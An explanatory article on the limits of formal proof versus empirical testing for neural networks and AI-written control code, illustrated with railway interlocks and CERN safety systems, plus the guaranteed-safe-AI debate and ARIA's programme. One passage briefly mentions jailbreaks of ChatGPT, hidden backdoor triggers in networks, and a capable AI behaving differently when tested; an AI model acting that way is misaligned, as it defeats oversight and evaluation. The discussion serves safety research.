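# The limits of formal verification for machine-learned and AI-generated components, compared with empirical testing

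## Interlocks, tests, proofs and learned components

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a model of a system has a stated property in every case the model allows. Empirical testing is running the system and observing what it does. Builders of railway signalling, aircraft controls and particle accelerators use both to show that a system is fit for service. This is harder for two newer kinds of component: neural networks, which get their behaviour from training on data, and code written by AI systems. Engineers disagree about how much can be proved about each, and about how well testing can make up for what can't be proved.

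The systems in question are *safety-critical*. *AC 25.1309-1B*, a US Federal Aviation Administration circular on system safety in large aeroplanes, describes a safety-critical function as one whose failure when needed would result in a catastrophe, meaning multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Regulators set a target rate for catastrophic failures in aircraft on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less, which is once in a billion hours, and no single failure may cause a catastrophe. European railways use the same number. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) lets a railway stop reducing a risk once it has demonstrated at most 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour, where the failure could lead directly to an accident with many victims. The figure is 10⁻⁷ where the likely accident would affect only a very small number of people and kill at least one.

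A failure rate per hour suits a relay that wears out, but a mistake in a program causes a failure every time a certain combination of inputs occurs. The European regulation calls this *systematic failure* and requires the railway to control such faults through safety and quality processes as strict as the numerical target. The FAA similarly recognizes that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, because nobody can determine all its states, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run. It therefore lets the applicant rely on disciplined development work that finds and corrects errors. A trained network with fixed weights also fails systematically, because the same picture gets the same wrong answer each time.

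### One set of points

An *interlock* is control logic that blocks an action unless stated safety conditions hold. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has interlocks on its test benches for superconducting magnets because the tests involve high voltages and very cold fluids. Railways use interlocks to control points, the movable rails that direct trains at a junction. If points move while a train is on them, the train may derail. According to *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2022), every signalling system follows the principle that it must positively confirm that the points are locked before a train may travel over them, and must hold them in place while the train does so.

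The machine that enforces such rules is often a *programmable logic controller*, an industrial computer that does one short job over and over. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC-PLC+*, describe its cycle:

1. The controller reads all its sensors and copies the readings into memory as one frozen snapshot.
2. It runs its program from top to bottom, using the snapshot and whatever it has stored from earlier cycles.
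3. It sends the results to the motors, valves and lamps it controls.
4. It does some housekeeping, such as network communication, and starts again.

A cycle typically takes between 1 and 100 milliseconds. The Solid State Interlocking, the main computer-based type on British main lines, runs on its own special hardware but repeats the same loop of polling, computing and commanding. The snapshot stays fixed during each cycle, so a train that arrives halfway through has no effect until the next one. This makes proof easier, because the controller's behaviour can be treated as a single step repeated indefinitely.

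A toy program for one set of points has four two-valued variables: whether the track over the points is clear or occupied, which way the signaller requests the points (left or right), which way the controller commands them, and which way it commanded them one cycle earlier.

```
previous := command
if track is clear then command := request
```

### The vocabulary of proof

A *state* of a system assigns a value to every input and stored variable. The toy controller has sixteen states, one of which is "track occupied, request right, command left, previous left". Each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states, a growth known as *state explosion*.

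A *specification* states precisely what a component must do or must never do. For the points, it is that the command must never change while the track is occupied. The rule that Iliasov and colleagues check on real interlockings is almost as short. Whenever a set of points is commanded to a new state, all the tracks over it must be "proved clear", which in railway usage means that the detection equipment has positively reported them clear.

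An *invariant* is a property that must hold in every state the system can reach. In the toy example, the invariant is that either the command equals the previous command or the track is clear. An *inductive invariant* holds at the start, and every possible step preserves it, even a step from a state the system never reaches. The toy invariant is inductive, and proving this doesn't require listing the sixteen states. At the start, the command equals the previous command, so the property holds. If the track is clear in the new snapshot after a step, the property holds whatever the command does. If the track is occupied, the program leaves the command unchanged, so it equals the previous one.

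Suppose a programmer splits the work over two cycles, so that the controller checks the track in the first and moves the points in the second without checking again. The track is clear in the first cycle, so the controller grants the request. A train then arrives, and the points move under it in the second cycle. That sequence is a *counterexample*, a concrete input or series of steps that breaks the stated property. *Model checking* is a kind of formal verification that automatically covers all states of a finite model and returns a counterexample if the property fails.

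A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved, so a sound verifier will not pass the two-cycle program. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every question in its class. For the correct toy program, a complete verifier eventually confirms the invariant instead of returning "unknown". An incomplete verifier may also raise a *false positive*, a reported violation that cannot occur in the real system. For example, the program might read a stored "route locked" flag instead of the detector, while other logic always sets the flag before a train can get there. The points would be safe, but a prover that also checks the impossible state, with a train present and the flag unset, would report a violation. Real interlockings contain many such shortcuts because, as Iliasov and colleagues explain, designers once had so little processing power that they tested some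 conditions and inferred the others.

Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, trace the incompleteness of verification tools to Rice's theorem, which implies that no tool can decide precisely, for every program, whether the program is correct. Some tools therefore need human help with the proof, some handle only a restricted class of programs, and some produce false positives or may never finish. Toolmakers try to keep their tools sound, since a safety proof that might be wrong is worth little. Interlock logic has an advantage because it can be described by a finite model, for which model checking is automatic, sound and complete, given enough time and memory.

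### What a test shows and what a proof shows

A tester needs no model, only the real controller, a sequence of inputs to feed it and a way to watch the outputs. A pass establishes that this controller, with this wiring, did the right thing on this run. An installer might cross two wires, so that the detector on the neighbouring track feeds the input for our points. A test with a train standing on the points can expose this mistake, but a proof about the program cannot.

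The two-cycle fault, by contrast, could easily escape a test campaign, because it occurs only if a train reaches the detector between one snapshot and the next, an interval of a tenth of a second at most. Darvas, Blanco and Molnár, who built CERN's verification tool for controller programs, write in *PLCverif Re-engineered* (2019) that invariants in general are very difficult to test, because a violation may occur only in very particular cases. A test is also limited to what the tester chose to look at. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026), Chen, Hu and colleagues replayed 157 faulty controller programs written by language models and compared their outputs with those of a correct program. Comparing the outputs after every cycle caught all 157 faulty programs, but comparing them only after the last cycle of each run missed 98, because their outputs had gone wrong earlier and were correct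 again by the end.

A proof covers the awkward interval and everything else in the model, but nothing outside it. Urban and Miné stress that even a sound and complete method is sound and complete only with respect to the model, which for a large system is often a simplification made by hand. A proof's *trusted base* is everything it relies on without proving: tools, compiler, hardware, sensors and assumptions about the surroundings. SafeCap, the tool described by Iliasov and colleagues, verifies only the computing stage of the loop, so separate safety arguments have to cover the hardware and the trackside wiring. One of their stated conditions is that points shown on the plan as always moving together must actually be wired to do so. Urban and Miné report that in aviation, under the software standard DO-178C, a proof about source code does not count for the compiled program unless the compilation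 is itself certified.

Engineers can extend the model to cover more of the system. *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026), a verification project for open-hardware controllers, supplements the usual model of the control program with a model of the hardware boundary that signals cross on a real device. This removes one assumption from the trusted base but adds another, that the new hardware model is accurate.

"Verified" on a report may mean only that a tool found no violation in a fixed number of cycles from the start, so violations could still occur later. Dantas and colleagues contrast this *bounded* result with *k*-induction. There, the tool shows that no violation occurs in the first *k* cycles, and then that any *k* good cycles in a row must be followed by another good one. Together these prove that no violation occurs in any cycle the controller runs. The two-case argument about the toy points was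 a proof of this kind with *k* equal to one.

### Trained networks and generated code

People speak of "AI components" as if they were one thing. For verification there are two, and they have little in common.

A *learned component* is usually a neural network. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds constants and applies a simple function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Training sets the weights by fitting them to data, without anyone writing rules. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) shows how hard the result can be to read by comparing two tiny networks, each with two inputs, *x* and *y*, and three ReLU units in the middle. In the first, the weights are all 1, −1 or 0, and a patient reader can work out that the network computes max(*x* − *y*, 0) + *y*, which is the larger of the two numbers. The second has weights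 such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03. In the examples given, it returns approximately the larger number, with 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93.

Although the three tests were consistent with this network also picking roughly the larger number, calculating by hand with the same weights gives 107.9 for the inputs 100 and 0. A reader could not spot this error by looking through the list of weights, even though this network has only a dozen or so and working networks can have millions.

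The network is still a precise sequence of instructions, so mathematics applies to it in principle, as Bollig points out. The specification is often the harder problem. Suppose a railway put a camera over the points and trained a network to report whether the track is clear. The specification should be "report occupied whenever a train is in the picture", but to prove that the network meets it, someone must first define, in terms of pixels, which pictures have a train in them. Bollig says the same about telling dogs from cats, and adds that if we could write the definition down, we probably would not need the network. Some narrower properties do have exact definitions, such as *local robustness*, which means that the answer does not change within a stated small distance of one given input. This is useful to know about a camera network, but it does not show that the track is clear when the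 network reports it clear.

Aviation regulators describe the same gap. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* attributes the difficulty to systems that achieve their performance "by learning rather than design", without the engineering principles that guide ordinary design. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, warned a conference of aviation directors that engineers may find it hard to describe such a system's behaviour fully by breaking requirements down from the whole aircraft to its parts. It also warned that they cannot separate the model's behaviour from the data and learning process behind it.

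An *AI-generated component* is ordinary program code or control logic written by a language model. The model is a learned component, but it does not run in the controller. Only the code it wrote does, and engineers can read that code, compile it and prove things about it with the tools they already use on human work. Chen and colleagues give an example in Structured Text, a Pascal-like language for controllers. They asked GPT-4o for a four-bit shift register, a small memory in which each bit moves one place along on every pulse. A correct program fills the last place first, so that no bit is overwritten before it has moved. GPT-4o's program filled the first place first, so the new value ran through all four places in one cycle. The program compiled, and a later reset hid the error in the test run. An engineer who reads the assignments in order can still see the fault, and a formal specification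 of the shift would also catch it, whereas a network that returns 107.9 has no comparable line to inspect.

Such errors are common enough to matter. In 9,632 attempts by eight language models at 301 controller tasks, Chen and colleagues found that 83.99% of the programs compiled and 72.07% also matched the correct program's outputs after every cycle of every test run. They add that passing shows agreement only on a finite set of runs, which is equally true of a program written by one person and tested by another.

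EASA's paper gives a rule of thumb for AI tools in general that also fits this case. A tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. This is at least practical for generated code, since reviewers can check the program against a specification without assessing the tool that wrote it. The camera network often has no specification to check against, and any that exists tends to cover only a small part of its task.

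A single system can contain both kinds. Suppose a language model writes the points program and the camera network supplies its "track is clear" input. The invariant about the points can be proved as before, because the proof doesn't depend on who wrote the program and takes the input as given. If the network reports an occupied track as clear, the points can move under the train even though the proof is correct.

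## Three views: prove it, test it, or monitor it

An engineer with a proved points program and an unproved camera network can respond in three ways. She can try to extend the proof to cover the camera, the track and the trains. She can run the camera beside a real railway and count its mistakes. Or she can leave the camera unproved and have a small, proved component overrule it when it would do harm. All three have serious defenders, and the disagreement between them predates modern machine learning.

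### The case for proof

In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. He therefore proposed developing a program together with its proof.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make the same complaint about AI systems in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They point out that testers evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They also describe failures that more testing might not catch. A network may contain a planted trigger that is cryptographically hard to find. A self-driving car may cover a million miles safely, but those miles no longer represent road conditions if other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. A capable system might recognise a test and behave differently during it.

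*Guaranteed safe AI* is a proposed family of designs in which a system comes with a quantitative guarantee. The guarantee requires a *safety specification*, a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable, and a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. A *verifier* produces auditable evidence that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

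An ordinary program proof uses little or no world model. The toy invariant about the points relates the command (an output) to the detector reading (an input). "No train derails at this junction" is a claim about an outcome, and to prove it the engineer needs a model of how trains roll, how long the points take to move and how the detector responds to a wheel. For the camera, she would also have to model light, weather and dirt on the lens.

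Where people are part of the surroundings, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model should allow a set of possible behaviours, and that the verifier should check every one without guessing which are likely. The toy proof treated the signaller this way, with no assumption about when he asks for the points to move, so it holds even if he is careless or malicious.

The guarantee can vary in strength. It may be a proof that the system never breaks the specification, a sound upper limit on the probability that it does, or, failing both, an estimate of such a limit that converges on the right value with more computing time. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0, which gives no guarantee, to 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read and check. Ad hoc tests and standard test suites are at levels 1 and 2. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the tool can report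 after a finite run how much of the state space it has left uncovered.

They also give a rule for an imperfect world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy proved safe for *n* steps will be safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound shrinks quickly for a controller. A cycle of 100 milliseconds gives 864,000 steps in a day, so with an error probability of one in a million per step, the guaranteed probability of a safe day is about 42%. The true probability may be much higher, since most modelling errors don't cause accidents, but the proof doesn't establish that. To reach the railway target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour this way, the model would have to be wrong fewer than three times in 10¹⁴ steps.

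Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want safety to be proved, not just shown to be probable. No system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible, so they regard proof as the one constraint that a cleverer opponent cannot get round. They call for *proof-carrying code*, which is software that comes with a formal proof that it meets its specification, and for hardware that runs software only after checking its proof. Checking a proof takes little computation and requires no trust in whoever found it, so even an untrusted AI could supply one. Their example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design and spread a virus. Under their proposal, the design software, graphics chips, DNA synthesiser and drones would not run without a proof of safety.

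They divide the work into four steps: discover the algorithm, write the specification, write the code, and prove that the code meets the specification. They want people to keep control of the specification, with AI helping to make it complete, and expect AI to take over the coding and proving. They also expect that powerful deployed systems will mostly not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify easily. A network would help to discover a method, and AI tools would then turn that method into ordinary code. On this plan, the railway would run a readable program with the same skill as the camera network, if anyone could extract one, instead of the network itself.

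Little software has been proved correct, usually because of the cost. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) gives the figures for seL4, a small operating-system kernel that its developers proved correct. In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C. The proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or about 23 lines of proof and half a working day for every line of code. He argues that for most systems, bugs cost less than a proof would, and users bear that cost anyway.

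Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would change this calculation and bring formal verification into the mainstream. Language models were getting good at writing proofs, and he thought the process could become fully automatic within a few years. Invented nonsense does little harm in a proof, because a small checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. The hard part would then be the specification, since someone must still know whether the proved properties are the ones that matter. He counts this as progress because a specification is much quicker to write than a proof. His argument applies to code, however, and does not help verify the camera network.

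### The case for measurement

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) made an early case against program proof in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because their colleagues read the proof, teach it, reuse it and find its mistakes. Proofs about programs, they said, never earn that trust because they are so long and dull that nobody reads them. Mechanical proof checkers have since answered much of this objection, but they cannot establish that the specification is right, so somebody still has to read the specification.

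Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, raised a difficulty that no checker removes. A proof can establish what follows from a program's text and the rules of its language, but a physical machine running the program is subject to cause and effect, and people learn what it does by observation, as they would with the crossed detector wires.

Andrew Dickson applied this reasoning to AI in 2024, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. In a later essay, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a co-author of the Dalrymple paper lists it as one of the two most substantive critiques. Dickson's argument has five premises.

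His starting point is close to Fetzer's. Proofs hold for systems of symbols, and physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to guarantee that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing. He cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so a perfect proof of the software would not reduce the other 80%.

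Dickson's second premise is that the AI threats people most want proofs about are too complex to model. To predict precisely what a new virus does to people, a computer would have to simulate it inside a human body over years. In 2022 a leading group simulated a single, deliberately minimal cell for 20 minutes, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. His third premise is that even a good model needs starting-state measurements, few of which exist. Google scientists who mapped about one-millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

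His fourth premise is about timing. He grants that AI will get better at finding proofs, but he sees little sign that it will supply the missing models and measurements before the dangers arrive. His fifth premise is about using a finished proof. Anyone can check a proof in mathematics, but a proof about a DNA synthesiser helps only if the physical machine matches the one described in the proof, and somebody has to keep inspecting its chips and wiring to confirm that it does.

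Dickson concludes that formal verification will keep providing roughly what it does now, which is software with fewer internal faults and somewhat safer cars and drones. Engineers will still have to estimate how often a drone crashes or a bridge fails, which they mostly do from records of earlier drones and bridges.

### The replies to Dickson

In the comments, Omohundro agreed with most of the specific points but concluded that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones so that their safety is provable. He rejected the premise about physics. He wrote that the known laws cover everything in ordinary experience, and that each engineering discipline has its own formal models, which some researchers are now encoding in proof software. Another participant objected that nobody predicts even the freezing of water from those laws alone, and that engineers rely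 on approximations fitted to measurements. That objection seems sound, because a proof about a steel rail will use a measured strength of steel, however good the equations are.

Omohundro also appealed to Gödel's completeness theorem, which he took to mean that any safety property a system has must have a formal proof. But the theorem guarantees a proof only for what follows logically from the stated axioms, and Dickson doubts that the axioms describe the machine.

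Some of the disagreement is about how much the advocates promise. Dickson thought they wanted failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe, a formal-methods researcher, replied that the guaranteed-safe framework requires a limit on the probability of harm. Dickson answered that guaranteeing a 1% chance of making a pathogen is worth little when an adversary is looking for the weak spot. Railway and aviation practice partly supports both positions, because regulators accept a rate above zero, but 10⁻⁹ per hour is so close to zero that establishing it would take a very good model.

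*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concentrates on the world model, which it argues can be inexact as long as it is a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that it allows everything the real system can do and probably more. For example, the model might specify only that a temperature is below 50. If the specification holds for everything the model allows, it holds for the real system too. Gaps in the starting data also matter less, because the model covers a range of starting points. A railway engineer reasons this way when she assumes that a train may arrive at any moment.

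In the comments under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one critic called it "risible" to claim that anyone could build models of this kind that are also informative. A commenter on the same essay asked how to overapproximate human psychology. The signaller example suggests that allowing for any human behaviour won't work for a chatbot. A proof can let the signaller do anything because the interlock stands between him and the points, but nothing comparable stands between a chatbot and the person it persuades. If the model lets that person do anything, it allows every kind of harm, and no useful specification will hold in it.

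Dickson's premise about biology partly addresses a stronger claim than his opponents made. Dalrymple and colleagues speak of synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and a machine could meet that standard by comparing each order with a list, without simulating a person. But they also describe an AI "bioengineering agent" that would verify whether the risk of harmful use of a given sequence stays below a set limit, relative to a model of how molecules cause disease. His objection still applies to that proposal.

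### The case for a monitor

People who favour a monitor accept much of both arguments. They doubt that anyone will soon prove a large network safe or that tests will find every dangerous case. So they leave the complex component unproved and prove a small one that watches it and can switch to a simple fallback.

Monitoring is appealing mostly because the program to be proved is small. A team proves the monitor once, and can then retrain or replace the large component without redoing the proof. The team has to specify which situations on the track are dangerous, which railways have long experience of doing, but doesn't have to define a train in pixels. Interlocks already guard against dangerous decisions by human signallers, without any proof that the signallers' decisions are correct.

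Advocates of proof want monitors too. Dalrymple and colleagues would check during operation whether the world still fits the model. Because nobody can safely switch off the controller of a moving car, they would add a trustworthy backup that brings the system to a safe state. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The engineers modelled the contact between the ball and soft rubber with three extra springs. This approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, though no one had certified how large its error could be. A monitor could detect when real data diverged from the simulation and hand over to a backup controller.

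Monitoring is still worthwhile even with a formal guarantee, because the guarantee is relative to a model and monitoring checks that model. The critic who found sound models laughable thought monitoring was an excellent idea, but said it would be pointless if anybody really had a guarantee. That would be true if the guarantee were about the world rather than a model.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

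A British programme has been testing the case for proof in practice since 2024. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the £59 million programme, which Dalrymple launched at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder. He wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a *gatekeeper* that verifies its outputs.

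Nine teams began work on applications in spring 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford team set out to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British power grid using many small learning systems. Grid operators had avoided such methods because they lacked safety guarantees.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that was to develop specialised machine learning. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and that many of the skills he had meant to fund would probably arrive anyway. Ammann reports in the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18 million set aside for this work went into tools instead. ARIA also dropped a planned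 second call for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, though it let existing projects run to their scheduled end.

Nora Ammann now directs the programme, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. It is due to finish at the end of 2027 and has two parts. The first is an open-source toolkit with which large numbers of AI agents are meant to write formally verified code and models. The second applies such methods. Under it, ARIA is giving £22 million to eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. They range from containing AI agents to securing code on millions of Android devices. ARIA also accepts further proposals in quarterly batches and expects to fund a few.

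The new direction has a precedent in HACMS, an earlier American military research programme. In that programme, verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Ammann notes that the effort needed for proofs has scaled badly as systems grow, a problem the toolkit is meant to address.

Rapid AI progress looks likely to make proofs easier to produce sooner than Dalrymple's original plan allowed for. But it also leaves less time for the other half of the plan, agreeing on rules, and Ammann now thinks timely international consensus on gatekeepers is less likely. According to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, Dalrymple told The Guardian in January 2026 that the science needed to assume advanced AI is reliable was unlikely to arrive in time. He said the next best thing was to "control and mitigate the downsides".

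Cybersecurity is also a field where Dickson would expect proof to do well, because it is mostly code. ARIA says it made the change because of urgency, and Ammann still names energy, transport and medical devices as later targets. The change is therefore weak evidence that proof is infeasible for physical systems. The eight projects have not yet produced results showing how widely the new tools can be applied.

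### Where the views part

Engineers can settle a good part of this dispute by looking at particular systems, and five questions matter most.

Dijkstra's argument depends on the gap between how many of an interlock's states a test campaign can reach and how many a prover can cover, and on whether the prover can cover all of them for a full-sized station in a reasonable time. The choice of invariant also matters. A proof that the points never move while the detector reports a train gives little assurance if a short wagon can stand where the detector misses it, and a monitor built on the same invariant would miss the wagon too.

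The case for measurement depends on what testing can show. A regulator who asks for no more than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour needs to know how many failure-free hours would support that rate, and whether those hours still count as evidence after the traffic or the software changes.

Advocates of proof disagree about neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro would mostly exclude them from deployed systems, while Dalrymple and colleagues would keep them and look for simplified models that a verifier can handle. Which plan is realistic depends on how large a network current tools can verify, and for which properties.

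Someone still has to write the specification for generated code. Kleppmann expects this to require human expertise and careful thought, perhaps with AI agents translating between formal and ordinary language. If one model writes both the program and the specification, both can contain the same misinterpretation of the request, and the proof will then succeed even though the program doesn't do what the user asked.

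## Why interlock logic cannot be tested exhaustively, and how proof covers it

A controller with *n* yes-or-no inputs has 2ⁿ possible input combinations. Ten inputs give 1,024 combinations, which a tester could work through in a few days. Sixty-four inputs give about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and a test rig that tried a million of them every second would need about 585,000 years. A rig a thousand times faster would finish in about 585 years, but adding ten inputs would bring the time back up to about 600,000 years.

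Sixty-four variables is also small for an interlocking. The program for a larger railway station can have thousands of closely connected variables, according to *Verification of solid state interlocking programs* by James, Lawrence and colleagues.

### A function with 2¹⁸⁴⁶ cases

The Super Proton Synchrotron (SPS) is a CERN particle accelerator with 16 access zones. Its personnel protection system monitors the doors and emergency handles of these zones, keeps people out while the beam is on, and stops the beam if somebody opens a door.

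Each zone has its own controller, but all 16 run the same program. Configuration settings record which doors a zone has and which *safety chain* each door belongs to. A safety chain is a group of doors and the devices that must stop the beam when one of the doors opens. CERN often changes the accelerator, and this design saves its engineers from rewriting the program each time. But the program therefore has to be right for every configuration the settings allow, including ones that no zone has yet.

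In *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software*, Fernández, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report how they verified parts of this program before the system went into service. One function, SIF-X1, checks whether each safety chain is safe. It should output 1 for a chain if all the chain's doors in the zone are closed, their emergency handles are armed and the zone's access point is safe, and 0 otherwise. In a zone with two doors, one in chain 0 and one in chain 1, opening the door in chain 1 should make chain 1 unsafe and leave chain 0 unchanged.

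The settings take up 94 words of 16 bits each and four single bits, and the inputs take up 21 words and two single bits. Together they total 1,846 bits, which gives 2¹⁸⁴⁶ combinations, or about 5.0 × 10⁵⁵⁵. Testing a single zone with its settings fixed would still leave 338 input bits and more than 10¹⁰¹ combinations.

PLCverif, CERN's verification tool, builds a mathematical model from the program text, simplifies it and passes it to a model checker. The engineers wrote the requirement as 16 logical statements, one for each chain, and PLCverif proved all 16 in 41 seconds.

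The number of input combinations makes exhaustive testing infeasible, but it is a poor guide to how hard a proof will be. SIF-2, another function in the same system, controls the change between beam and access modes and has only about 6.5 × 10⁹¹ input combinations. Yet PLCverif needed 93 seconds to check one of its properties and 147 seconds to check another, and found errors both times. SIF-X1 has far more variables but handles them all in much the same simple way, which probably explains why it was faster to check.

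### Stored values and timers

The requirement for SIF-X1 mentions only current inputs and settings. Most control logic also depends on values stored in earlier cycles, and then the input count understates the problem. Fernández, Darvas and Blanco (2014), in *Formal methods applied to PLC code verification*, give a one-line example:

```
output := (input1 and input2) or stored
```

The output must be off whenever both inputs are off. If a tester tries all four combinations of the two inputs while the stored value is 0, all four tests pass. But the program is wrong, because the output comes on with both inputs off if the stored value is 1. In a real controller, the tester usually can't set that value by hand and has to find a sequence of inputs that leads to it.

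The tester is therefore testing sequences of input combinations, and these multiply much faster than single combinations. Ten yes-or-no inputs over ten cycles have 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

Timers add more states. A 30-second timer in a controller with a 100-millisecond cycle counts through 300 values, so it can multiply the number of states by about 300. If a fault appears only when the timer runs out, no test shorter than 300 cycles will find it. Timers also make verification harder. In *Working Together for Safer Systems*, Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues describe how CERN helped the German accelerator laboratory GSI verify its access system. They found functions with timing particularly hard to model because signal values have to carry over from one cycle to the next.

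CERN's OnOff object is a standard piece of code for controlling anything that switches on and off, such as a valve, a heater or a motor. It has about 600 lines, 60 inputs and three timers. If all 60 inputs were yes-or-no, they would have about 10¹⁸ combinations. The full model, which includes numerical inputs, internal variables and timers, has about 10²¹⁸ potential states.

### Formulas instead of lists

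A verifier that checked these states one by one would do no better than the test rig, so *symbolic* methods use formulas to describe whole sets of states at once. With 64 doors, for example, the single formula "door 17 is open" covers half of the combinations, about 9 × 10¹⁸.

Suppose a program reports a zone as "safe" only when all 64 of its doors are closed. To prove that door 17 is closed whenever the program reports "safe", the tool searches for a case where the report is "safe" and door 17 is open. An open door 17 makes the report "unsafe", so no such case exists. This two-step argument covers all 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations of open and closed doors.

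A program called a *SAT solver* does this kind of search on a large scale, looking for values that make a logical formula true. The verifier gives it a formula that means "the program behaves as written and the property fails". If no values make the formula true, the property holds in every case.

James and colleagues produce such formulas from *ladder logic*, a graphical language that resembles a diagram of relay circuits. Their tool turns each rung of the ladder into an equation that gives the new value of one output in terms of inputs and other outputs. Substituting every rung into the next could make the formula very large when alternatives are nested, so the tool gives each intermediate result a name and its own short equation.

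The solver is not guaranteed to be quick, because every known method takes exponential time on some formulas. State explosion can therefore return as a search that takes too long to finish. James and colleagues note that industrial problems usually have a simple underlying structure despite their size, which makes the approach practical.

### Leaving out what doesn't matter

Most requirements concern a small part of the program. To find that part, a tool starts with the variables in the requirement, adds every variable that can affect them, and repeats this step until it finds no more. It then deletes the rest of the program. Engineers call what is left the *cone of influence*. The requirement holds in this reduced model exactly when it holds in the full one.

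The 2014 slides by Fernández and colleagues give figures for OnOff. The last row covers one real requirement about how the object switches between modes.

| Model of OnOff | Variables | Potential states | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 255 | about 10²¹⁸ | not verified |
| Reduced | 118 | about 10³⁶ | 160.8 s |
| Reduced for the one requirement | 33 | about 10¹⁰ | 0.5 s |

Building the smallest model took 12.6 seconds, much longer than checking it.

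The reduction depends on the requirement. *Applying model checking to industrial-sized PLC programs* (Fernández Adiego, Darvas and colleagues, 2015) reduced OnOff for another requirement to a model with 4.3 × 10²⁶ potential states, of which only 4.9 × 10¹⁴, or about one in 900 billion, were reachable. In the other states, every variable holds a value it is allowed to hold, but the program never reaches them. These unreachable states cause most of the trouble with proofs by induction.

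Sometimes the cone of influence is still too big to check. The same group tried to verify a whole control program for liquid nitrogen storage, part of the cooling for CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The program has 17,500 lines, and its model had 31,402 variables and 10³¹⁹⁸⁵ potential states. The cone of influence for one requirement still had 3,757 variables and 10⁵⁰⁴⁸ states, and the model checker could not handle it.

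The requirement was that a heater must receive the command to switch off whenever the control sequence is in its "stop" step. Fernández Adiego and colleagues kept the variables closest to that command and let the ones just beyond them take any value in any cycle. They could then remove all the variables further away. The simplified model is a sound overapproximation, so a property that holds in it also holds in the program. If the property fails in the model, the simplification may be the cause, so the engineers restore another layer of variables and try again. The proof succeeded on the fourth attempt, with 32 variables, and the final check took 4.5 seconds.

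They proved about 30 requirements of this program in the same way. The proofs assume that standard objects such as OnOff meet their own specifications, which the engineers check separately.

### Unrolling the program

A verifier also has to check behavior over time. *Bounded model checking* does this by unrolling the program, which means making one copy of the program's formula for each cycle and feeding the results of each copy into the next. A solver then searches for inputs that lead from the starting state to a violation. The tool starts with one cycle and adds another each time the solver finds none.

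This method is good for finding mistakes because it produces a complete sequence that an engineer can replay, but it proves nothing about cycles after the last copy. James and colleagues tried it on a small interlocking in service on the London Underground, with about 600 variables and 350 rungs, to show that the program never commands a set of points both ways at once. The tool found no violation in 1,000 cycles, then ran out of memory. After they cut the program to the 60 or so relevant rungs, it reached 2,000 cycles, which is three minutes and 20 seconds of operation at 100 milliseconds a cycle.

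Induction proved the same property for any number of cycles in 0.71 seconds.

### Induction on a set of points

An inductive proof needs only one copy of the program. As with the toy controller, the tool checks that the property holds at the start and that a single step preserves it. It doesn't work out which states are reachable, so it has to consider steps from every state where the property holds.

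Take a set of points with three variables. *O* is 1 if a train occupies the points, *L* is 1 if a route has locked them, and *M* is 1 while they are moving. All three start at 0, and four rules apply:

- The points start to move only if *L* = 0.
- A train enters only if *L* = 1 and *M* = 0.
- A route locks the points only if *M* = 0.
- The lock releases only if *O* = 0.

Moving points may stop at any time, a train may leave at any time, and only one event happens in each step. The property to prove is that *M* and *O* are never both 1.

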